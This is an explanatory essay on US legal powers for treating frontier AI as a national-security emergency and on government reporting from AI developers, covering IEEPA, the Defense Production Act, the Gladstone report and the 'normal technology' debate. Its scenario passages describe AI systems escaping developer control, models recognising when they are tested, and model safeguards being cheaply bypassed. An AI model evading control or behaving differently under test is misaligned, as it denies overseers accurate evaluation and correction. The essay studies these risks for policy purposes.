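# Whether advanced AI is a national-security emergency, and what governments should be told about frontier models

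## What counts as an emergency in law, and what the government can demand to know

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The few companies that build these models are mostly American and include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Since 2023, officials, companies and outside researchers in the United States have argued over whether advanced AI is dangerous enough, soon enough, to justify powers that Congress wrote for wars and crises. They have also argued over whether the government should collect information from the developers, and how much. People tend to answer the two questions together, although the law on emergencies and the law on information-gathering only partly overlap.

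Most of the argument concerns two kinds of harm. Misuse occurs when people use a model to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. This can happen even when the model works as its developer designed it. Loss of control occurs when an AI system causes harm by acting outside what its developer or user authorized. It does not require anyone to be malicious, though carelessness can make it more likely.

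### Three meanings of "emergency"

In the strict legal sense, a national emergency exists because the president has declared one under the National Emergencies Act. The declaration lets the president use powers that other statutes grant only during a national emergency.

Much of what commentators call emergency action needs no declaration of emergency. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, is available in peacetime, as are export controls. An administration that uses such a law to command an AI developer is treating AI as an emergency, whether or not it has declared one. Interest in these powers extends beyond security hawks. In *The White House*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, listed the DPA and emergency economic powers among its tools for AI policy.

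Senators, chief executives and scientists also use "emergency" more loosely, to mean that AI is urgent. The claim may be right and may move Congress to act, but it has no legal effect of its own.

Confusing these meanings leads to weak legal arguments. When President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the DPA to require reports from developers, some opponents objected that AI was not a "national emergency". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum by the legal research group LawAI written while the order was in force, called the objection legally dubious. The DPA's powers depend on "national defense", a different and very broad term. The objection would better suit a challenge to a formal declaration of emergency, though even there the law does little to define "emergency".

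### How a declared emergency starts and ends

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to regulate emergency powers that presidents already had. A Senate special committee had found four old declarations still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 declaration on the banking crisis and Harry Truman's 1950 declaration on Korea. Congress deliberately left "national emergency" undefined in the Act. According to *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the House bill would have required the president to find a proclamation "essential" to the country's defense, safety or well-being. A Senate committee removed this language because it considered it too broad and ambiguous and feared that readers would take it as a new grant of power. The limits therefore have to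 come from whichever statute the president invokes.

Under the U.S. Code, the president declares the emergency and must name the provisions of law under which he or his officers will act. Until he does, none of the powers reserved for emergencies is available. The emergency ends if Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it or the president proclaims it over. It also lapses on its anniversary unless the president has published a notice of continuation in the ninety days before. Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on termination.

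Congress has made little use of that review. In the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Michael Greene counted 16 termination resolutions over the Act's history, of which one had become law by February 2025. He found that Congress treats the six-month vote as optional rather than routine. Ending an emergency became harder in 1985, when Congress began to need a joint resolution, which the president can veto, instead of a concurrent resolution, which he does not sign. An unwilling president can therefore usually keep an emergency in force with the support of a third of one chamber.

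A court reviewing an emergency declaration about AI could take one of several routes that the Congressional Research Service has outlined. Judges might apply the dictionary meaning of "emergency", roughly a sudden and unforeseen danger that calls for prompt action. A risk that researchers have described in print for years is hard to call unforeseen, though a particular incident might fit the definition well. Judges might also decide that they have no workable standard and leave the matter to the president. Or they might rule on the president's action without deciding whether an emergency existed, as the Supreme Court did in the tariff cases of 2025–26.

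### IEEPA: foreign threats, and the tariff ruling

Those cases concerned the U.S. Congress' *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA, 1977), the statute that presidents invoke most often after declaring an emergency. LawAI cites a count in which it was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies. To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

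IEEPA also lets the president obtain information, a power that people debating AI tend to overlook. The president may require any person to keep full records of a covered transaction, to report on it under oath before, during or after it takes place, and to hand over the contracts, letters and other papers related to it.

The foreign-source condition is the main obstacle to using IEEPA for AI. A hostile state that rents American computing power to train a model for cyberattacks easily meets this condition, but a model that escapes its developer's control in a Virginia data center does not, unless someone can show a substantial foreign cause. IEEPA therefore suits some kinds of misuse far better than it suits loss of control.

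IEEPA also bars the president from regulating or prohibiting the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format. Congress wrote this exemption with publications, films and news feeds in mind. It is unsettled whether the exemption also protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and LawAI declined to predict the answer. The exemption does not cover exports that the government already controlled under parts of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed that Act in 2018 and replaced it with a new export-control statute, so how the old cross-reference now works is open to dispute.

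Two emergency declarations bear directly on AI. In August 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14105 declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI. It was meant to restrict American investment in those sectors abroad, and the only country it named was China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The other declaration, from 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity from abroad. Biden relied on it in his separate 2023 order on AI to require cloud-computing providers to run "know your customer" checks, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. The rule would have required providers to verify their foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of a capable model usable for malicious cyber activity.

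That second use shows how broadly the government can apply an old emergency. IEEPA requires a new declaration for any new threat, yet the government used an eight-year-old finding about hackers as the basis for tracking AI training. Supporters could reply that the threat was the same, but with better tools. LawAI observed that the cloud provision drew much less controversy than the DPA reporting duty in the same order.

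Both declarations concern foreign threats. As of October 2026, no president appears to have declared an emergency aimed at frontier models built in the United States. IEEPA's wording would make such a declaration awkward, though not impossible. A president could name foreign theft or misuse of American models as the threat, then regulate the developers through their dealings with foreign customers.

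How much a president could do under IEEPA depends partly on the tariff litigation. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner. No president had used the 1977 Act for tariffs before. In February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to "regulate … importation" does not include the power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that every other verb in the clause describes a way of sanctioning foreign actors or of "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and that none of them raises revenue.

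The ruling changes less for AI than the headlines suggested. It leaves the powers to investigate, block and prohibit unchanged, and the phrase about domestic actors describes an American AI company with overseas customers quite well. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) rightly called the holding narrow but significant.

The passages with the widest implications did not win a majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for steps of extraordinary economic and political significance. There Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend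 to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain open, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way, and three justices dissented. A developer who challenged an IEEPA licensing scheme for AI models could quote that part of Roberts's opinion, but lower courts would not have to follow it.

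### The Defense Production Act

The DPA does not require a declaration or a foreign threat. Congress passed it during the Korean War, and three of its original seven titles remain in force. GAO, the audit office of Congress, summarizes them.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to accept a contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities. To use the priority power, an agency rates a contract "DO" or the higher "DX", and every rated order goes ahead of every unrated one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used this power to get masks and ventilators made on the government's schedule. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

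Some lawyers have asked whether Title I could be used to restrain AI as well as speed up production. LawAI considered whether officials could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. It judged either step unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, since even in the pandemic the government used Title I to increase production. The Trump administration's later threat to use Title I against Anthropic led to a dispute over how far the title reaches. CSET, a security and technology center at Georgetown University, favored wider use of the DPA for AI supply chains but suggested that allocation might better wait for a real emergency, such as armed conflict or a rival state's breakthrough in AI.

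Title III lets the government expand domestic capacity through loans, guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments. The president must personally determine that the product is essential to national defense. In March 2023, Biden used it for printed circuit boards and chip packaging. The government can attach conditions to its contracts, which gives it some influence over the firms it funds, but a company that doesn't want the money can ignore Title III.

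Section 705, in Title VII, is the most important power for reporting. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he considers necessary to administer the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has mostly used it to survey defense-related industries, and last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994. Those surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas the 2023 order required continuing reports. LawAI thought the order's use of section 705 was legally defensible but unusual for peacetime, and noted that President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that such peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately" on American businesses.

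Section 708, in the same title, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Under such an agreement, rival developers could share findings about dangerous capabilities, or even agree on a pace for larger training runs, without fear of being prosecuted as a cartel.

The reach of the Defense Production Act depends on the meaning of "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly widened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, the Act's authorities now cover preparing for and recovering from natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies. Official guidance also mentions cyberattacks and pandemics. A serious AI-enabled attack would easily fall within these categories.

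Critics object to this breadth. Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have turned a mobilization law into a general tool of economic intervention. Nine days after he published, on 22 October, President Trump determined that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defense, which could open federal funding for them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Congress shows little sign of narrowing the term "national defense". In April 2026 a House committee approved by 41 votes to none a bill that would expand it again, with an emphasis on public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The main check is that the Act has always had a sunset clause, so Congress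 must keep renewing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains.

Grabow's complaint is fair as a criticism of policy, but it is a weak legal argument against applying the DPA to AI, because the breadth he objects to is in the statute.

### Export controls and "is informed" letters

Export controls also operate without a declared emergency. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. Its control list has more than 3,000 entries. Some need a license for every destination, others only for certain countries. The regulations define "export" broadly enough that showing controlled software to a foreign employee in California can count as one. Other rules apply to particular foreign buyers, or to uses such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

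BIS normally changes these rules by publishing a regulation, often after public comment. It can act much faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular export or activity risks contributing to a prohibited use or user. From then on, the company needs a license for that export or activity. On 26 August 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received a letter that immediately required it to have a license to sell certain chips to China and Russia.

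The speed appeals to officials, but nobody outside the company has a chance to contest the evidence beforehand, and other firms may not know what standard BIS applied.

Export controls have two weak points when applied to AI models. Software that a developer has published without restriction generally falls outside the regulations, so BIS has little power over a model whose weights anyone can download. A rule against publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that barred the publication of encryption software. LawAI thought the government might do better defending a rule on weights, because they instruct a computer and no human can read them as expression, but it considered the law very uncertain.

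### A ladder of information-gathering

None of these statutes creates a complete system for learning about frontier models. A government can ask for anything from a voluntary briefing to an inspector stationed at the developer's offices. The table lists six steps, from least to most demanding, with the American powers that might support each.

| Step | What the government gets | Possible legal basis |
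|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | Whatever the developer chooses to disclose | None needed; DPA section 708 can protect agreements among companies from antitrust suits |
| Incident notices | Word that something has gone wrong, after the event | A contract term, a new statute, or arguably DPA section 705 |
| Periodic reports | Regular answers to set questions on training, security and test results | DPA section 705; IEEPA for foreign transactions |
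| Document demands | The developer's own records, including unflattering ones | DPA section 705 subpoenas; IEEPA; Federal Trade Commission industry studies |
| Testing access | Results that officials produce themselves on the model | Consent, or a condition in a contract or license |
| Standing inspection | Continuous sight of work inside the company, including unreleased models | Probably new legislation |

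The steps differ in how far officials must trust the developer. A periodic report contains only what the company thought to measure and was willing to write down. Demanding internal documents can reveal where opinions inside the company differ from the report, but officials have to know what to ask for. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection and competition, can compel companies to provide confidential business information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing, so document demands need not involve security law.

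Testing lets the government check a claim for itself, but it requires staff who can run the tests and a secure way to handle a model that criminals or foreign spies would like to steal. No statute in LawAI's survey gives federal officials a clear right to test any frontier model. The memorandum suggests indirect routes, such as using IEEPA to make foreign sales conditional on a safety evaluation, or writing audits into federal contracts. A developer with no foreign sales and no government business could avoid both.

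Standing inspection would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping resident inspectors at power plants. It is the only step that would reliably show officials how a company uses a model internally before release. It is also the most intrusive and would be hard to build from existing powers. LawAI likewise concluded that a comprehensive regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

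Someone's position on this ladder does not determine what they should think about emergency powers. A person can consider talk of an AI emergency overblown and still want quarterly reports, much as BIS has surveyed industries in quiet years. The government could also use emergency powers without requiring any disclosure. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, after proclaiming a national emergency, close or seize certain electronic devices. On an aggressive reading, which LawAI considers untested and unlikely to be used, those devices could include the computers in a data center. Shutting down a data center this way would use one of the most drastic powers in federal law without telling officials anything new about the model inside.

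The two questions overlap in one respect, the need for evidence. A government without reports or testing access has to judge any claim of emergency from what developers publish and what leaks. That is a reason to collect information before anyone proposes declaring an emergency. The civil-liberties objection is that an open-ended reporting duty based on a defense statute makes such powers routine. Ordinary legislation with a stated purpose and an expiry date would answer much of that objection, but Congress would have to pass it.

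## The 2024 report to the State Department and the general argument over emergency treatment

In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) made the fullest early case for treating advanced AI as an emergency. They argued that AI was creating risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and that the government had to act faster than ordinary policymaking allows. The State Department commissioned the work in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract with Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives government employees technical briefings on AI.

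According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024), the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone began briefing officials on AI risks in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year the company reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The department did not tell Time what it decided.

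Over thirteen months, Gladstone spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, security experts and AI safety organizations. It also had formal and informal contacts at the leading developers. CNN's Matt Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (2024) that Gladstone had met technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

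The 2024 report to the State Department names two threats. The first is weaponization, the use of AI to design or carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, including by a state that has stolen an American model. The second is loss of control. The report argues that competition makes both worse, because the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people across the economy, could expect most of the rewards and so has reason to put speed ahead of security.

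### Interim safeguards, compute limits and emergency powers

Harris and colleagues wanted the executive branch to act first. Within one to three years, it would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose interim safety rules on developers, create an interagency task force to enforce them, and tighten export controls on the AI supply chain. Congress would then use the time gained to create a permanent agency with power to license frontier models and to establish civil and criminal liability for developers. Treaties and an international inspection agency would follow.

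The legal basis for the interim rules was uncertain. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the full document in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), noted that it listed four existing laws, including the DPA, and that it acknowledged they might not apply.

The licensing system would have used compute thresholds, quantities of training computation above which a rule applies. The authors derived them from the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. A longer timeline gives planners more warning. In their worked example, they aimed for 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, under worst-case assumptions. They divided models into tiers at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers in the tier starting at 10^24 would have needed a license, and nobody would have been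 allowed to train a model in the top tier.

Most of the reaction focused on these numbers. Mowshowitz pointed out that an outside estimate put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, so the example threshold would have outlawed a product already on sale. He thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic threshold for a ban. One of the report's authors replied under his post that all the thresholds were illustrations of a method, and that any fixed number would soon go out of date. The reply is accurate, but readers still can't judge how great a burden the plan would impose, since nearly all of that burden depends on where the agency sets the thresholds.

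Other proposals went further than licensing. According to Time, the report said the government should urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail for violators. It also raised the idea of blocking research that makes AI training more efficient, though it acknowledged that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

The emergency powers were narrower than this. As Mowshowitz described them, officials could suspend a developer's license, order it to halt certain capabilities or take precautions, and, in the extreme case, declare a general moratorium. A company could sue for its economic losses if the order later proved unjustified. The report recommended that Congress define these powers in a new statute, and did not claim that the president already had them.

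### How officials and experts received it

The report's cover page carried a disclaimer, and a State Department official told Egan that it did not represent the government's views. Asked about the report, a White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order and called on Congress to legislate. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a threshold without some outside shock. He noted that existing policy used thresholds to trigger reporting, and said a ban on open models might move their developers to Europe.

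Outside experts disagreed more about the report's evidence than about its subject. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" alongside many real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Mowshowitz already believed most of the report's claims about the developers but thought it would fail to persuade an informed skeptic. To show that the companies lacked countermeasures against loss of control, the report quoted three people out of some 200. Those three could easily have been the most worried, and the authors did not say how many others agreed.

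The best-known statistic has the same weakness. Gladstone privately asked experts at frontier developers how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Egan noted the report's own caveat that these were informal estimates, probably subject to significant bias. Mowshowitz added that the wording was odd, since an election swung by AI might count. No obvious event of the kind occurred in 2024, but that doesn't refute the estimates, since even a forecaster who said 20 percent thought such an event was unlikely.

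Gladstone also had its own interests, since it sold briefings to the government and recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone by the time the report was published, and he launched a political action committee for AI safety legislation the same day. These facts are reasons to ask for evidence that others can check, though they don't make the argument wrong.

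### Detection, escalation and response

Four months later, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) approached the problem as emergency planners would. *AI Emergency Preparedness* examined whether the federal government would notice a disaster coming, whether the warning would reach a senior official, and whether that official could do anything about it. The paper considered disasters that were plausible, as planners do for pandemics and terrorism, and did not try to estimate how likely they were.

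The 2024 report to the State Department describes three scenarios. In the first, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research tenfold, loses track of what the system is doing, and then loses control of it. In the second, a foreign power steals the weights of such a system with an insider's help while the American developer is holding back to build safeguards. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model whose safeguards appear to stop it from helping with biological weapons, and within months someone finds a cheap way around them.

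The response fails at a different stage in each scenario. Biden's order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but it didn't cover a dangerous capability that an engineer noticed outside a formal test. A junior official who heard of the danger might not know whom to tell, just as the first officials the Harris brothers briefed thought AI was another office's job. A senior official might not see why software that does AI research is a security matter. If the weights had already left the developer's control, nobody could get them back.

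Most of the group's ten recommendations are modest. They include monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. An administration could start several of them if it had a budget and the companies' consent.

For the first scenario, Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of the system, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. They expected the United States to nationalize such work over the following weeks or years. They cited no statute for the 48-hour halt, and neither IEEPA nor the DPA offers much support for stopping an American company's work because of a domestic threat. Even a president who received the warning in time might therefore lack clear authority to carry out the plan.

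### The emergency argument, premise by premise

Together, the two documents argue that advanced AI could cause severe and irreversible harm, that this harm could arrive before Congress can legislate, and that developers will see it coming before the government does. They conclude that the state must be able to act first, on incomplete evidence.

The leading opposing view appears in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policy, and that its effects on society will take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They add that drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse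 if AI turns out to be normal.

Few participants deny outright that severe and irreversible harm is possible, but they disagree about how much follows from that. Wasil and colleagues support the premise largely with the opinions of prominent people. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, and Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50 percent. Wasil and colleagues concede that their own takeover story, taken as a specific prediction, "seems quite unlikely". Harris and colleagues likewise acknowledged that the case for loss of control rested on theory because there was no direct evidence either way.

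That was a fair description of the evidence in 2024. Later tests of models on cyber and biological tasks, and the agent incidents of 2026, are better evidence because they show what systems did, but they still do not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

Planners would reply that nobody waits for proof before writing a pandemic plan. That is a convincing argument for plans, drills and hotlines, because little is lost if the danger never comes. It is a weaker argument for a moratorium. Almost any disaster scenario involving a general-purpose technology is plausible, so a rule that allows coercion whenever harm is plausible rules out very little.

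The argument from irreversibility has firmer support, at least in one respect. Nobody can recall model weights once a thief has copied them or a company has published them, whether or not one believes in superintelligence. This is a good argument for strict security at the developers and against a late emergency order, which would come after the useful options were gone.

**The harm could come before legislation.** Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that the American government usually acts after a disaster. Congress reformed financial regulation after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent, and the Federal Aviation Administration was created after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher doubt that anyone could recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than people, and worry that even an agency with full legal authority would write rules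 too slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that commentators confuse progress in AI methods with effects in the world. Before a new capability has those effects, it has to become a product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show clear gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Safety concerns also slow adoption. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

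This is strong evidence about jobs and productivity but much weaker evidence about attacks, because a criminal group does not need to retrain its staff or satisfy a regulator before using a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They now stress that slow adoption supports their view of the labor market, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

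Slow adoption also offers little protection in the first of the preparedness scenarios, in which the danger arises inside a developer before any customer has the model. The 2025 essay assumes that risk comes mainly from deployment. Someone who thinks a system could cause serious harm while its developer is still using it internally will reject that assumption, and adoption figures cannot settle the disagreement.

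**The two sides nearly agree that developers know more than the state.** Wasil and colleagues expect company researchers to be the first to spot a dangerous capability. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a leading goal of policy. In 2026 they listed transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety research as common ground that the federal government had still not acted on.

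The premise justifies collecting information, but it does not obviously justify giving orders. It may be a reason not to give them, because an agency that knows less than the company it regulates can easily stop the wrong project or miss the dangerous one.

### Acting first, and stopping afterwards

Even if all three premises hold, the government still has to specify what it would act on. A hostage crisis or a bank run is a specific event, whereas "AI" covers a chatbot, a protein model and a hypothetical system that runs its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. If they are right, it would be a poor basis for a legal order.

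Officials can measure compute, but the capability that a given amount represents changes over time. Time quoted Gladstone's own warning that better algorithms deliver more capability for less computation, and that controls on computing power could eventually become impractical. Tests for dangerous capabilities address the concern more directly, but a capable model may recognize that it is being tested, as happens in the preparedness scenario. An order triggered by an actual incident would have a clear object but might come too late. A carefully drafted statute could still work despite these problems, but they make a general declaration about "AI" a bad idea, because it would leave every choice to the officials using the power.

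Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to judge particular measures. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it rests on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government through unilateral authority. The more of these conditions a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be. By this test, a moratorium imposed by emergency order meets all three to a high degree, while a reporting duty that Congress enacts is mildly precautionary and does not bypass normal government.

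Critics object to stronger measures partly on practical grounds. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are public and open models trail the best closed ones by months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps publication. The critics ask advocates of emergency treatment to say in advance where these restrictions would stop.

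The historical precedents are mixed. In the 1990s the government limited exports of encryption software, sought a back door into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive branch actions eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce. By contrast, the surveillance powers that the FBI gained in response to terrorists' use of dynamite largely won acceptance. Restrictions do not always last, but reversing one can take years of litigation, and a company under a mistaken order may not be able to wait that long.

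Declared emergencies have a worse record, since Congress almost never ends one. The government also reused the 2015 cyber declaration to track AI training, a purpose nobody had in mind when the president made it. That reuse is stronger evidence of a problem than how long emergencies last, because the government can renew a declaration every year to keep sanctions on the same target.

Advocates can answer that a government without a suitable law will still act in a crisis, by stretching whatever statute comes closest. It would be safer to write a narrow power beforehand, in calm conditions, with a trigger, an expiry date and compensation for mistakes. This is the best argument for emergency treatment, and the Gladstone proposal partly fits it. But it is an argument for new legislation, and it doesn't support a president using existing emergency laws for the same end.

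Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, thought the report left out an important objection, that governments often regulate badly and interested parties reshape proposals before they become law. He still favored having a power to make a company stand down, but he judged the plan by what would remain of it once it became law.

### What had changed by 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less comfortable about cyber risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks by saying that there was work to do "but we're on track". In their 2026 essay, he and Kapoor grant that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that limits on access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They rate voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention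 that could, if done well, give defenders time, and they describe export controls on chips as modest.

They still put resilience first, meaning the capacity to withstand harm from any source. They argue that bug bounties, automated testing and faster patching did more for internet security than restricting computers would have done. Against biological attack, they favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI. They acknowledge that governments have neglected this work because it needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while an executive order against a few companies needs neither. They expect harsher and less effective measures to follow if policymakers do not invest in resilience.

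Their 2026 essay deals with misuse, so for loss of control a reader has to rely on the 2025 claim that people and organizations will stay in charge. DNA screening does not help much with a system already acting on its own inside a data center.

Some of their critics have also made concessions. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted the 2026 reply, accepts that AI will change jobs and growth slowly but thinks its unpredictable new capabilities justify extraordinary regulation. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), also considers the two men closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but objects that the labor market is the wrong test of whether a technology is normal. Mark and Scher, who are among those who most want controls, had already turned from emergency powers to licensing. They accept that emergency law might cover a dangerous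 model in a true crisis, but they want an approval system in place long before one and conclude that this would require a new act of Congress.

The "normal technology" view is compatible with some regulation of AI. Its authors say governments must regulate AI in high-stakes uses as they arise, and a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell notes that the view's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

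### A worked example with invented figures

Much of this disagreement is about how likely a disaster has to be to justify a given measure. Simple arithmetic helps clarify the question, but all the figures in this example are invented and should not be taken as estimates.

Let p be the probability that the disaster would happen without the measure, over the period the measure would be in force. Let L be the loss if it happens, r the share of the expected loss (p × L) that the measure would avert, and C the measure's total cost. The measure is worth its cost if p × r × L exceeds C, or equivalently if p exceeds C ÷ (r × L).

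Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of $1 trillion and has probability p. A reporting duty that costs $10 million and averts 1 percent of the loss pays if p is above 0.1 percent. A broad restriction on developers that costs $10 billion and averts 10 percent of the loss pays only if p is above 10 percent. The restriction's threshold is a hundred times higher because it costs a thousand times as much but averts only ten times as much of the loss.

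| Probability needed | As above | Loss of $10 trillion | Measure works a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Broad restriction | 10% | 1% | 100% |

Someone can therefore consistently support the reporting duty and reject the restriction, and at a probability of 2 percent that is the right combination. Someone who puts the probability at 20 percent should want both, and should prefer the restriction if only one is possible, because above about 11 percent its extra benefit outweighs its extra cost. The private guesses Gladstone collected, which were for a vaguer kind of event, range from 4 to 20 percent. They fall on both sides of the restriction's threshold and far above the reporting duty's.

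Raising L lowers both thresholds and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. This is why claims about extinction are so powerful in this debate but don't help in choosing a policy. If the loss is effectively infinite, every measure that might help at all passes the test, including measures that contradict each other.

The result also depends on r, the share of the loss that a restriction averts. If open models catch up within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, r may be only 1 percent. If the disaster were certain, the restriction would then do no more than break even. If it also takes tools away from defenders, r could be negative. A supporter could answer that a few months are enough to patch the most important systems, which would raise r.

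The assumption that the reporting duty would avert 1 percent of the loss is no safer, because a report averts nothing until someone acts on it. The figure depends on all three of Wasil and colleagues' stages. Suppose reports reveal the danger half the time, the warning reaches a senior official in a fifth of those cases, and the official prevents the disaster in a tenth of the cases that reach them. Multiplied together, these make 1 percent. If a clear legal power to pause a model raised the last figure from a tenth to a half, the duty would avert 5 percent of the loss and would be worth its cost at any probability of disaster above 0.02 percent, not counting the cost of the power itself.

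## The reporting rule for large training runs, 2023–2025

For about a year, the United States required frontier developers to report to the government. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created this requirement using the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. The rule banned nothing and required no license, but it became one of the most disputed parts of the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

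### What section 4.2 required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports on "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). It defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, so the definition covered both misuse and loss of control.

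Companies developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and what the company had done in response.

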